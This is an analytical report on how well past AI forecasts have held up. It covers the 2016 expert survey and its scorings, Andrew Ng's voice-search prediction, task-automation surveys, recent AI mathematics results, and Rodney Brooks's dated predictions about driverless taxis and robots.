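Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about tasks instead of jobs. They defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. In their example, AI could not replace a lawyer but could do half of the lawyer's tasks. They approached people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed the survey. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks already, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

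The survey's median respondent also gave even odds of AI reaching 50% of tasks by 2028, 90% by 2043 and 99% by 2068. (In a 2016 survey, the median forecast was that AI would outperform people at all jobs in 120 years.) The date for 50% doesn't quite fit the earlier answers, since a straight line from 40% in 2023 to 60% in 2028 passes 50% in early 2026. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that these estimates were rough and depended on how the question was worded.

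The first deadline passed in 2023, but there is no good way to tell whether AI could do 40% of human tasks by then. That would require a list of every task, a test for each one, and a rule for whether stacking shelves counts as much as designing a bridge. The starting figure of 21.5% for 2018 is also uncertain, because it was an opinion.

The evidence for single occupations is better. Broady and colleagues cite an estimate by the AI company Anthropic, based on how people use its models, that nearly 75% of programming tasks are automatable. That is well above 60%, but programming is unusually well suited to AI. The 2028 forecast looks plausible for desk work and much less plausible for nursing or construction.

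### Andrew Ng and the voice searches

In September 2014, Ng, then at Baidu, told a meetup in San Francisco that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", according to VentureBeat (2014). One in ten of Baidu's search queries already came by speech. He argued that talking and taking pictures were more natural than typing, that it was easier to photograph a handbag than to describe it, and that better speech recognition would help people who couldn't read. The share would have had to grow by about 38% a year to get from 10% to 50% in five years.

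People later repeated Ng's forecast as "half of searches will be by voice in 2020". This version leaves out images and adds up to a year to the deadline. It also covers everybody's searches, while Ng may have meant only Baidu's. These changes could easily affect whether the forecast counts as correct. If people had spoken 30% of their queries and used images for another 20%, only Ng's original forecast would have been correct.

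Ng's forecast is much better defined than the job forecasts, because a search company can count spoken queries in a way that nobody can count "automatable" tasks. But an outsider can't score it without those counts for September 2019. Surveys of voice search can't replace them, because they measure how many people use it, including those who speak only one query in a hundred.

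## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about all human tasks at once, which makes the answers nearly impossible to check. An earlier survey, from 2016, asked about 32 separate tasks, including folding laundry, writing a school essay and beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft. Most of these forecasts are easier to check, because a machine either has or hasn't done the task. The respondents also gave probabilities, so Brier scores can measure the accuracy of their forecasts (lower is better).

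Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, ran the survey with four colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). They answered in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The survey had a response rate of 21%, which would be a problem if the people who replied were unusual. The team compared them with a random sample of people who hadn't replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. The invitation also didn't mention the survey's subject, so people with strong views about AI had no special reason to reply.

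### How the questions worked

Each respondent got four of the 32 tasks at random, in one of two versions, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sets out in full:

- The years version asked how many years it would take until the task was feasible with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.
- The probabilities version asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

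A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Some respondents were asked how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee, their median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years, or 2018, the end of 2021 and 2026.

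The median dates below are the 50% dates from the years version, because both people who first scored the survey used them. Grace and her colleagues combined the two versions in their paper and got somewhat different dates.

The samples were small. Only 31 people considered the question about proving theorems, for example, and presumably about half of them saw each version.

The answers also look heavily rounded. Of the 32 median dates, 15 fall exactly ten years after the survey, and 23 are a multiple of five years away. Speech transcription, Lego assembly and pop songwriting were all expected in 2026, which would be unlikely if respondents had modelled each task separately. These forecasts are expert intuition, and respondents probably said "ten years" for tasks that seemed hard but that they could imagine AI doing.

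### The first two scorings

Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the survey in early 2023. His method, which Levermore (2023) explains in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, had four steps:

1. Nobody outside a lab can see whether a task is feasible, so he looked for public achievements instead. He allowed a year for a lab to do the work, which meant that tasks feasible 5.5 years after the survey should have been done by February 2023.
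2. He took the probability that the median respondent gave for 5.5 years, rounding it down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Anything below 10% he rounded up to 10%.
3. He judged whether a machine had done each task.
4. He averaged the Brier scores.

He found that machines had done 10 of the tasks, but some of his judgements were close calls, and he was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that the respondents had expected about 9.

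Levermore published two versions of the scoring, one with a Brier score of 0.19 and another (2023) with 0.21. The verdicts and probabilities in his table give 0.21. Of the 24 tasks with a 10% forecast, the 18 that were not done add 0.01 each and the six that were done add 0.81 each. The seven 50% forecasts add 0.25 each, and one correct 90% forecast adds 0.01. The total is 6.80, or 0.2125 when divided by all 32 tasks. Changing one of those six "done" verdicts to "not done" would lower the score to 0.19.

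He then asked how the respondents would have scored if they had expected everything later or sooner:

| Forecasts | Version with 0.19 | Version with 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| All 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| All 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| All 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Moving the predicted dates earlier or later makes the score worse, so as of 2023 the researchers were not generally too optimistic or too pessimistic, which is a better result than most of the forecasters in this report achieved.

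But the researchers were much better at guessing how many tasks machines would do than which ones. Over 70% of their total penalty came from the six tasks that machines did even though the researchers had thought it unlikely. Someone who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.216.

Levermore's own test of this made the researchers look better. He randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once and got a much worse score than theirs, 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers did know something, though not a lot, about the order in which AI would master the tasks, and Levermore's rounding hides some of what they knew.

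The writer Scott Alexander was more impressed and called the survey's accuracy "mind-boggling". In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he compared the median dates with what had happened by 2023 and counted six that were too early and six too late. His favourite example was the school essay, which the researchers expected AI to manage in 2023 and which he thought it had managed that year.

The count of six and six depends on how much leeway he allowed. By the dates in his own table, five tasks were overdue, and AI had achieved three others up to a year late and six early. Still, he found only one task whose outcome fell outside the range between the researchers' 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2022, but it hadn't.

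### The Putnam competition

One of the survey's 32 tasks was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. The median forecast for AI doing this was 2051. AI has since improved greatly at mathematics.

In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human had scored 90. The model solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. It wrote, checked and revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, until a proof passed 64 separate checks. A student in an exam wouldn't have time for that much checking, but the task as worded had no time limit.

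The 2025 Putnam exam gave the same result. The best human got 110 points and the median entrant got 2, according to *LEAP* (2026). *Goedel-Architect* (2026) compares provers and lists the program Numina-Lean-Agent as having solved all twelve problems. By October 2026, the system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench. These are past Putnam problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

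So the forecast's signed error is −26 years. The forecast was too late even allowing for the researchers' uncertainty, since the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would get this far by 2031.

### Theorems fit for top journals

The hardest mathematical task on the list was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for the top journals, including coming up with the theorems. The median forecast was 2066, the latest for any of the 32 tasks.

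The most famous evidence that this date was too late is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which compiled all 175,187 files without an error.

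Alpöge played a real part in this. He chose the problem, had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Claude supplied much of the technical work in areas where Alpöge says he isn't an expert, and Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. Other people are now trying to understand it. The second draft of Rubinstein's explanation for human readers was 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

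The Riemann hypothesis result therefore shows that AI can produce mathematics of the highest standard, but it is weak evidence that AI can do so "autonomously" and, as a single theorem, no evidence that it can do so "routinely". The 372 results that OpenAI published six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, are better evidence for both. They concern open problems from most areas of mathematics, and an unreleased model produced them all. Most came from giving one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

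*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, which is about 234 solutions, or 6% of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others. A 6% success rate is arguably routine for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. A mathematician who solved one in seventeen major open problems, spending an afternoon on each, would be the best who ever lived. Leech and colleagues considered at least three of the problems worthy of a Fields Medal.

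AI has done least to satisfy the last part of the definition, "generating the theorems to prove", because people chose the 4,000 problems. A case from August 2026 may show some progress on this part. A member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had already shown, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Nobody had asked it for that theorem, though it was an obvious one to try.

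It seems right to count the task as done in 2026, for a signed error of −40 years. The survey asked only whether a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, and a model that can solve hundreds of open problems could very likely be made to propose some too. A stricter judge could wait for better evidence, but even if that took until 2030, the error would be −36 years.

The median respondent did give a 10% chance of this happening by mid-2026. Forecasts made much later also missed it. In June 2026 the best AI model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test set by mathematicians. Howlett (2026) reported this as a mediocre grade in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In July the forecast on the website Metaculus was still that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s, and just before the proof it was around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many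 users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably a bit earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

### The milestones in December 2026

Twenty-eight of the 32 median dates had passed by December 2026. The other four were for the two mathematical tasks, for translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text (2036), and for writing a New York Times bestseller (2046).

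The table covers sixteen of the tasks. The arrival dates up to 2023 are Alexander's. He and Levermore agree on every task except the essay, which Levermore didn't think AI had managed by February 2023.

| Task | Median date | What happened | Verdict and signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Hundreds of open problems and the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Too late, −40 |
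| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 118 points against a human best of 90, 2025 | Too late, −26 |
| Write Python code for quicksort, a sorting method, from a description and examples | 2026 | Done in 2021 | Too late, −5 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Too late, −4 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Too late, −4 |
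| Explain a program's moves in a game to a layman | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Too late, −4 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | Done in 2019 | Right, 0 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | Done in 2023 | Right, 0 |
| Answer easily searchable questions better than an expert | 2021 | Done in 2022 | Too early, +1 |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | Not done by early 2023 | Too early, at least +1 |
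| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | Not done by early 2023 | Too early, at least +2 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | Not done by early 2023 | Too early, at least +2 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not done by early 2023 | Too early, at least +3 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Not done by early 2023 | Open |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | Not done by early 2023 | Open |
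| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | Not done by early 2023 | Open |

The predicted dates for laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and phone banking had already passed when Levermore and Alexander did their scoring, so the researchers expected these too soon, even if machines have done them since. But a machine could still have done the Lego, race and Top 40 song tasks on time between 2023 and the middle of 2026. The same is true of nine other tasks, including translating as well as an unskilled bilingual and playing a random computer game as well as a novice.

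Success on a task that people find hard doesn't tell us much about success on one that they find easy. AI systems could write history essays before they could win at Angry Birds, so a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to do all twelve of these.

Even with those twelve tasks still open, the total can be roughly checked. The median answers to the probabilities version add up to 12.9 tasks feasible within ten years. AI had done at least twelve by mid-2026 (the ten on Levermore's list, the essay and the Putnam), and it did the theorems task within months. So even if AI had done no other task on the list since 2023, its total would have matched the forecast from the half of respondents who answered that version.

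The half who answered the years version expected AI to do more of the tasks, about 18 within ten years if we round their answers down as Levermore did. AI has kept pace with that forecast only if it has done about five more tasks since 2023. So whether the researchers as a whole were too optimistic depends partly on which version of the question we use.

### Why mathematics came before laundry

The researchers gave later dates to tasks that are harder for people. Alexander noticed that they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten years away and hard-sounding ones about fifty years away. The Putnam naturally seems very hard, since the median entrant in 2025 scored 2 points out of 120. Children can play Angry Birds, which got the second-earliest date on the list, after poker.

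Machines did eight of the tasks before their median predicted dates, and all eight involve only text, code, sound or images. The five tasks that were clearly overdue in 2023 were three kinds of game-playing, a robot task and a telephone job. Levermore had already noted that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. The errors on his list were a few years at most, so the progress in mathematics has made this pattern far more extreme.

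One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof. A program can try thousands of arguments, discard the ones that fail and learn from the ones that work, without a person grading them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* both depend on this kind of checking, although the first uses a language model to do it. A robot folding laundry gets much slower feedback, and a person has to pick up the clothes it drops.

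This can't be the whole explanation, because Angry Birds gives the player a score after every level. Companies have probably also put less effort into Angry Birds than into famous mathematical problems, which bring them more attention and may lead to methods that help them build better models. The survey told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to do a task, so their forecast was right if a leading lab could have beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2020 with fifty engineers on the problem. Perhaps one could have, but there is no way to tell. The laundry forecast failed more clearly, because a robot that could fold clothes would be worth money and companies therefore had a reason to build one.

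### How the wording changed the answers

The strongest sign that respondents had no settled views was the gap between the answers to two similar questions. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2138.

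An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The predicted date for every occupation should therefore have been, if anything, earlier than the date for every task, but it was 77 years later. The simple medians were closer but still far apart, at 40 years for every task and 90 years for every occupation.

The survey introduced the two questions differently. Before answering the second, respondents had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a later date. This is a reasonable explanation of the gap, but it also means that the people who said 2061 hadn't thought about those jobs. The median date for automating AI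 researchers was 50 years away, ten years after the date for every task, even though "every task" should include the tasks that make up an AI researcher's work.

The difference was even bigger for probabilities. The median answer was a 10% chance within 20 years when the question was about every task, but 0.01% when it was about every occupation.

The two versions of the question also produced different forecasts for the narrow tasks, though with a smaller gap. People who answered the years version gave phone banking a 90% chance within ten years, while those who answered the probabilities version gave it 40%. For a Top 40 song, the figures were 50% and 27.5%. AI Impacts concluded that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for probabilities. Levermore disagreed with "consistently". Of the ten tasks he looked at, the probabilities version gave a later forecast for five, the same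 forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

This affects the survey's most celebrated hit, the prediction that AI would write school essays by 2023. The researchers gave that date only in the years version. In the probabilities version they gave a 25% chance by 2026, and the abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper also gives 2026, a date that combines both versions. Whether the researchers were exactly right about essays or three years too late therefore depends on whether we use the date from the years version or the combined one.

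Opinions also varied a lot among respondents. Those with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. When groups differ this much, the average depends heavily on who is in the sample, even though averaging can cancel out individual errors.

The survey was still useful for tasks that were a few years away. Respondents could draw on what their own field was working on, and their dates were roughly right on average. They had little evidence about tasks that seemed decades away, and their answers for theorems, the Putnam and full automation mostly reflect how difficult those things sounded in 2016.

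### The 2019 and 2022 repeats

Baobao Zhang, who was on the original team, ran a similar survey with other colleagues in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. That is almost the same date as in 2016, although the definition was slightly easier to meet, requiring machines to do "every or almost every" task that people can do now. Forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier.

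Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and about 740 respondents, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016. The respondents gave future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached. They expected the poker milestone in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, which Alexander and the two other judges he mentions accepted as meeting it. They expected AI to write quicksort code and sort unfamiliar images into groups in 2025, but it had done both by 2021.

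ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges decided that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Misleading questions are a weaker explanation for these errors than for the earlier ones, where a respondent who saw "win at poker" on a list of future achievements might reasonably have assumed that the survey meant something harder than what Pluribus did. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between how soon respondents expected a task and whether AI had done it.

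Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right and give much the same number whenever they are asked. He tested this by comparing the median dates from 2016 and 2022. The dates should have stayed the same if respondents had a fixed year in mind, and moved six years later if they had only a fixed delay in mind. The typical date moved three years later. On this view, some of the 2016 group's successes were luck, because for many tasks "about seven to ten years" happened to be a good guess in 2016 and a terrible one in 2022.

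The evidence since 2023 makes the 2022 group look considerably better. Three dates had moved sharply in the other direction, and Alexander treated them as outliers that distorted the average. Two of these were for mathematical tasks. The 2022 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2027 instead of 2051, and to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2037 instead of 2066. Their dates were 2 and 11 years too late, while those of the 2016 group, which Alexander had praised, were 26 and 40 years too late.

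## Rodney Brooks's list of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on his blog. He also explained how he had arrived at them, whereas the 2016 survey recorded what hundreds of researchers expected but not their reasons. He promised to grade his predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95, and has done so every year since.

Brooks has seen more of the gap between a demonstration and a product than most forecasters. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1984, ran its AI laboratory and then the larger one that replaced it until 2007, and started several robotics companies, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). One of them, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2018 he complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics could make wild predictions about AI and face no consequences for being wrong.

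*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) uses the labels NET ("no earlier than"), BY and NIML ("not in my lifetime"), the last meaning not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. Excluding spaceflight, the list contains 39 dates, of which 28 are NET, four are NIML, six are BY and one is "2025". So in 32 of the 39 cases, Brooks was predicting that something would not happen before a given date.

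### Reasoning from precedent

Brooks thought that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after somebody has shown that it works. He judged the delay by how far the technology had already come:

- If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, it was "a long, long way off", even if physics allowed it.
- If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off.
- If people already used versions of it widely and only gradual improvement remained, it might come fairly soon, provided anyone wanted it.

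Electric cars belonged to the last group, because manufacturers had been making brakes, wheels and windscreen wipers for over a century. It was much harder to predict a date for fusion power, because researchers had worked on it since the 1950s and still had no practical reactor.

He later described the list as a set of predictions about four different speeds. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, put rough numbers on them:

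| Stage | Time it takes | One of his precedents |
|---|---|---|
| From a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | The first model of an artificial neuron dates from 1943, but neural networks took over image labelling only in 2012 |
| Hype | About a year | Adverts for AI agents went from no San Francisco buses in mid-2025 to a great many a year later |
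| Wide deployment | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years | Electricity in the home, shipping containers |

Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong when they see a new research result every six months and assume that factories and hospitals will change at the same pace.

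He wrote these numbers eight years after the predictions, so they don't show that he had a formula in 2018. Several of his 2018 dates were earlier than his rules allow. What he calls his third law of robotics is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. But in 2018 he predicted that a robot that carries a package from a van into a house would be demonstrated no earlier than 2025 and in use no earlier than 2028, a gap of only three years.

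The more serious difficulty with arguing from precedent is deciding when a precedent no longer applies. A reader of the August essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had made too. His reply is a good reason to distrust the feeling of living at a special moment, but it isn't evidence about any particular technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that software needs 20 years to spread. Brooks could reasonably reply that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one, but then his rule would be about businesses, not software in general.

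### Ten of the predictions

The table compares Brooks's verdicts on ten predictions with what the evidence supports. The verdicts on robots rely mostly on his own reports, and his company sells a rival to the humanoid robots he criticises.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Right | Right, unless Chandler counts as a major city |
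| Such taxis over a wider area in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Pending, very likely right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with free choice of stops | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Too late, −8 |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | Too early, on the evidence he gives |
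| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Right if language models count, otherwise pending |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Probably right |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demo NET 2026 | Right | Right, unless four-legged robots count |
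| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Pending, very likely right |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025 | Right | Right |

### Taxis with free choice of stops

Brooks expected driverless taxis to use marked stops at first, as buses do, and to spread to ten big cities and then to fifty. Only after that, from 2032, would they pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, as Uber does.

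In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had "a service that looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years before his date. He still didn't mark the prediction as wrong, arguing that remote staff help the cars and that the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. His own rides support the second point. Waymos sometimes dropped him half a block from his house in the rain, and in the summer of 2026 one left him somewhere else altogether, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

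The complaint about stops is fair but minor. A service whose cars pull up half a block away is much closer to Uber than to a bus, and Brooks made a separate prediction for taxis with bus-like stops.

The remote staff are a better objection, but in 2026 Brooks stopped counting them against Waymo when he graded his fifty-city prediction. The change did not affect that grade, because no company was close to fifty cities. He should apply the same rule to his 2032 prediction, and that date would then be eight years too late.

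Brooks could have made a stronger defence by citing his original post, which said his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses". If Waymo loses money in San Francisco, the event arguably hasn't happened yet. But he didn't give this reason in 2025, and an outsider can't easily check whether a taxi service makes money in one city. A commenter in the discussion thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) complained that his standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it.

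The verdict also depends on the date of the assessment. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times wrote that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated", because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. But by the end of that year Waymo had given 4 million rides.

The earlier steps went better for him. Waymo's Chandler service opened to the public over a year before his NET 2022 date, but Brooks (2020) had already refused to count Chandler. One of his reasons was that most Americans wouldn't think of it as a major city. This is reasonable, although by his own figure it is the 84th largest in the country, so it would count towards his fifty. (From 2022 onwards his scorecards give this date as 2021, not 2022. He says he never edited that column, so it is probably a copying slip, and it doesn't change his verdict.)

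The ten-city date was one of Brooks's best predictions. He said "no earlier than 2025", which was close, since Waymo operated in three cities at the end of 2024 and passed ten during 2026. When he made the prediction, General Motors was promising a launch at scale in 2019. Brooks also specified that people would drive the same cars at other times, which he now thinks is unlikely to happen before 2050.

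Brooks got the order wrong because he reasoned from how cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages. He argued in 2018 that this had not been a simple one-for-one replacement, since cars needed paved roads and a new system of fuelling, and they changed the shape of cities. So he expected driverless cars to need special lanes, marked stops and garages closed to people, and he gave each of these a date. Instead, companies put the sensors and computing into the car and sent it out on ordinary streets. The comparison was still a good guide to how slowly driverless cars would spread. One reader had told him in 2018 that the sequence of inventions mattered more than the dates, and Brooks agreed that sequencing was part of his analysis.

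### The end of deep learning and the "next big thing"

At the start of 2020, Brooks thought that the popular press was "not quite at the tipping point" of declaring the era of deep learning over. In a post a year later, he marked the prediction as right, citing an Economist story headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". But that story was about AI's limits and did not declare the era over, though one that did may well have appeared elsewhere. Brooks also wrote in the post that hype was still the main subject of AI coverage.

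Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said that researchers had already published papers on it. Large language models became the centre of attention in 2023, and the key paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. Asked why he had been right, he appealed to precedent, answering, "Because it always happens that way", as quoted in New Savanna (2024).

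Language models do not fit the phrase "beyond deep learning" well, because they are deep neural networks. Brooks himself describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers. In January 2022 he reviewed the candidates, including transformers, the design that language models use, and all of them seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". Nothing else came along, but he gave himself a good grade.

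He can defend this with a reply he wrote in 2018. A commenter called Yann, apparently the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he meant only that the hype bubble around it would burst and that there would be "a new poster child" for the power of AI. ChatGPT did become a new poster child, but the bubble around deep learning didn't burst first. It grew much larger, with ChatGPT at its centre.

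The prediction was also fairly safe. By Brooks's account, AI has always had a next big thing, and neural networks alone had been it three times. Given that history, another was likely to emerge within a five-year window and to be based on work already published. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. In January 2021 he had even dismissed GPT-3, an early example, and thought its ramblings would keep it out of any serious product.

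### Conversation and household robots

Brooks thought a conversational agent would move quickly from the laboratory into use, because millions of people already had devices such as the Amazon Echo. In January 2024 he judged that half of the prediction had come true, because ChatGPT could talk without falling into obvious patterns but had no lasting memory. Two years later he said he had been too optimistic. He now wanted an agent to have some form of memory for events, probably a model that keeps updating itself, and to talk as if it understands people's emotions and expectations.

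Brooks is too hard on himself here. In 2018 he asked only for long-term context and a lack of repeated patterns. By 2025 commercial chatbots could draw on users' earlier conversations, which is a limited kind of long-term context but probably enough. So his changes to the criteria don't always favour him.

Brooks has been mostly right that progress in robots would take a long time. As of January 2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum cleaner navigate a house impressively well but can't climb a step. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots, which can climb, because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they get where they are going. Those are sensible criteria for a good product, but his prediction was about a robot that can "navigate around just about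 any US home", and he made a separate one about helping the elderly. Someone who counts four-legged robots could reasonably dispute his verdict.

Helping an elderly person out of bed is harder still, because the robot has to support a moving body without hurting it. Brooks says no existing robot can sense and control force well enough to do this safely. He reports demonstrations of single tasks in a few laboratories, but none that works repeatedly. In 2018 he hoped governments would foresee the shortage of carers and fund the basic research, but he thinks this hasn't happened.

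### Why "no earlier than" is easy to pass

Brooks noticed that a NET ("no earlier than") prediction is easy to get right, because it fails only if the event comes early. He had predicted that freeways would have no lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable garage where cars park themselves would open before 2023. By January 2022 he had realised that nobody was working on either idea, and he asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" He changed his verdict on the lanes to "too optimistic", although the prediction was technically right.

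How good his record looks depends heavily on these items. After his latest revision he treats 23 of the 39 dates as settled, and 18 of the 23 are NET dates:

| Which dates count | Right |
|---|---|
| All 23, on Brooks's verdicts | About 20 |
| Only the five that aren't NET | 4 of 5 |
| The same, without a "by 2017" date that had passed before he published | 3 of 4 |
| Those four, on a strict or a generous reading | Between 1 and 4 of 4 |

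Four predictions are too few to support much of a conclusion. Only the easiest, that the technical press would report on the limits of deep learning by 2018, is clearly right.

Brooks can also be compared with a far too cautious forecaster who wrote "not before 2050" next to all 18 of the settled NET predictions. Going by Brooks's comments, about 11 of the 18 events still hadn't happened by December 2026, so this forecaster would have passed those without knowing anything about robots or cars. Brooks passed 16, counting his early calls. The difference comes from the seven events that have happened or arguably have. Four of those are largely matters of opinion, such as when investors realised that a start-up needs more than deep learning. (Brooks admits that he was too pessimistic about the investors.) The other three are the first taxi service, the ten cities and the free choice of stops.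 Treated as best guesses, his NET dates were close for the first two and eight years too late for the third.

Still, some NET predictions deserve credit because many people at the time believed the opposite. Brooks predicted that battery-electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and critics on Twitter called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. His early dates for taxis contradicted companies that were spending billions of dollars on the assumption that he was wrong. A NET prediction deserves the most credit when it contradicts a specific promise, and very little when nobody is trying to make the event happen.

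### The 2026 revision

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. His summary is accurate for robots, since most of the capabilities he listed are further away than he had hoped, even where his NET predictions held. But driverless taxis came to San Francisco much sooner than he expected, and he didn't foresee language models at all.

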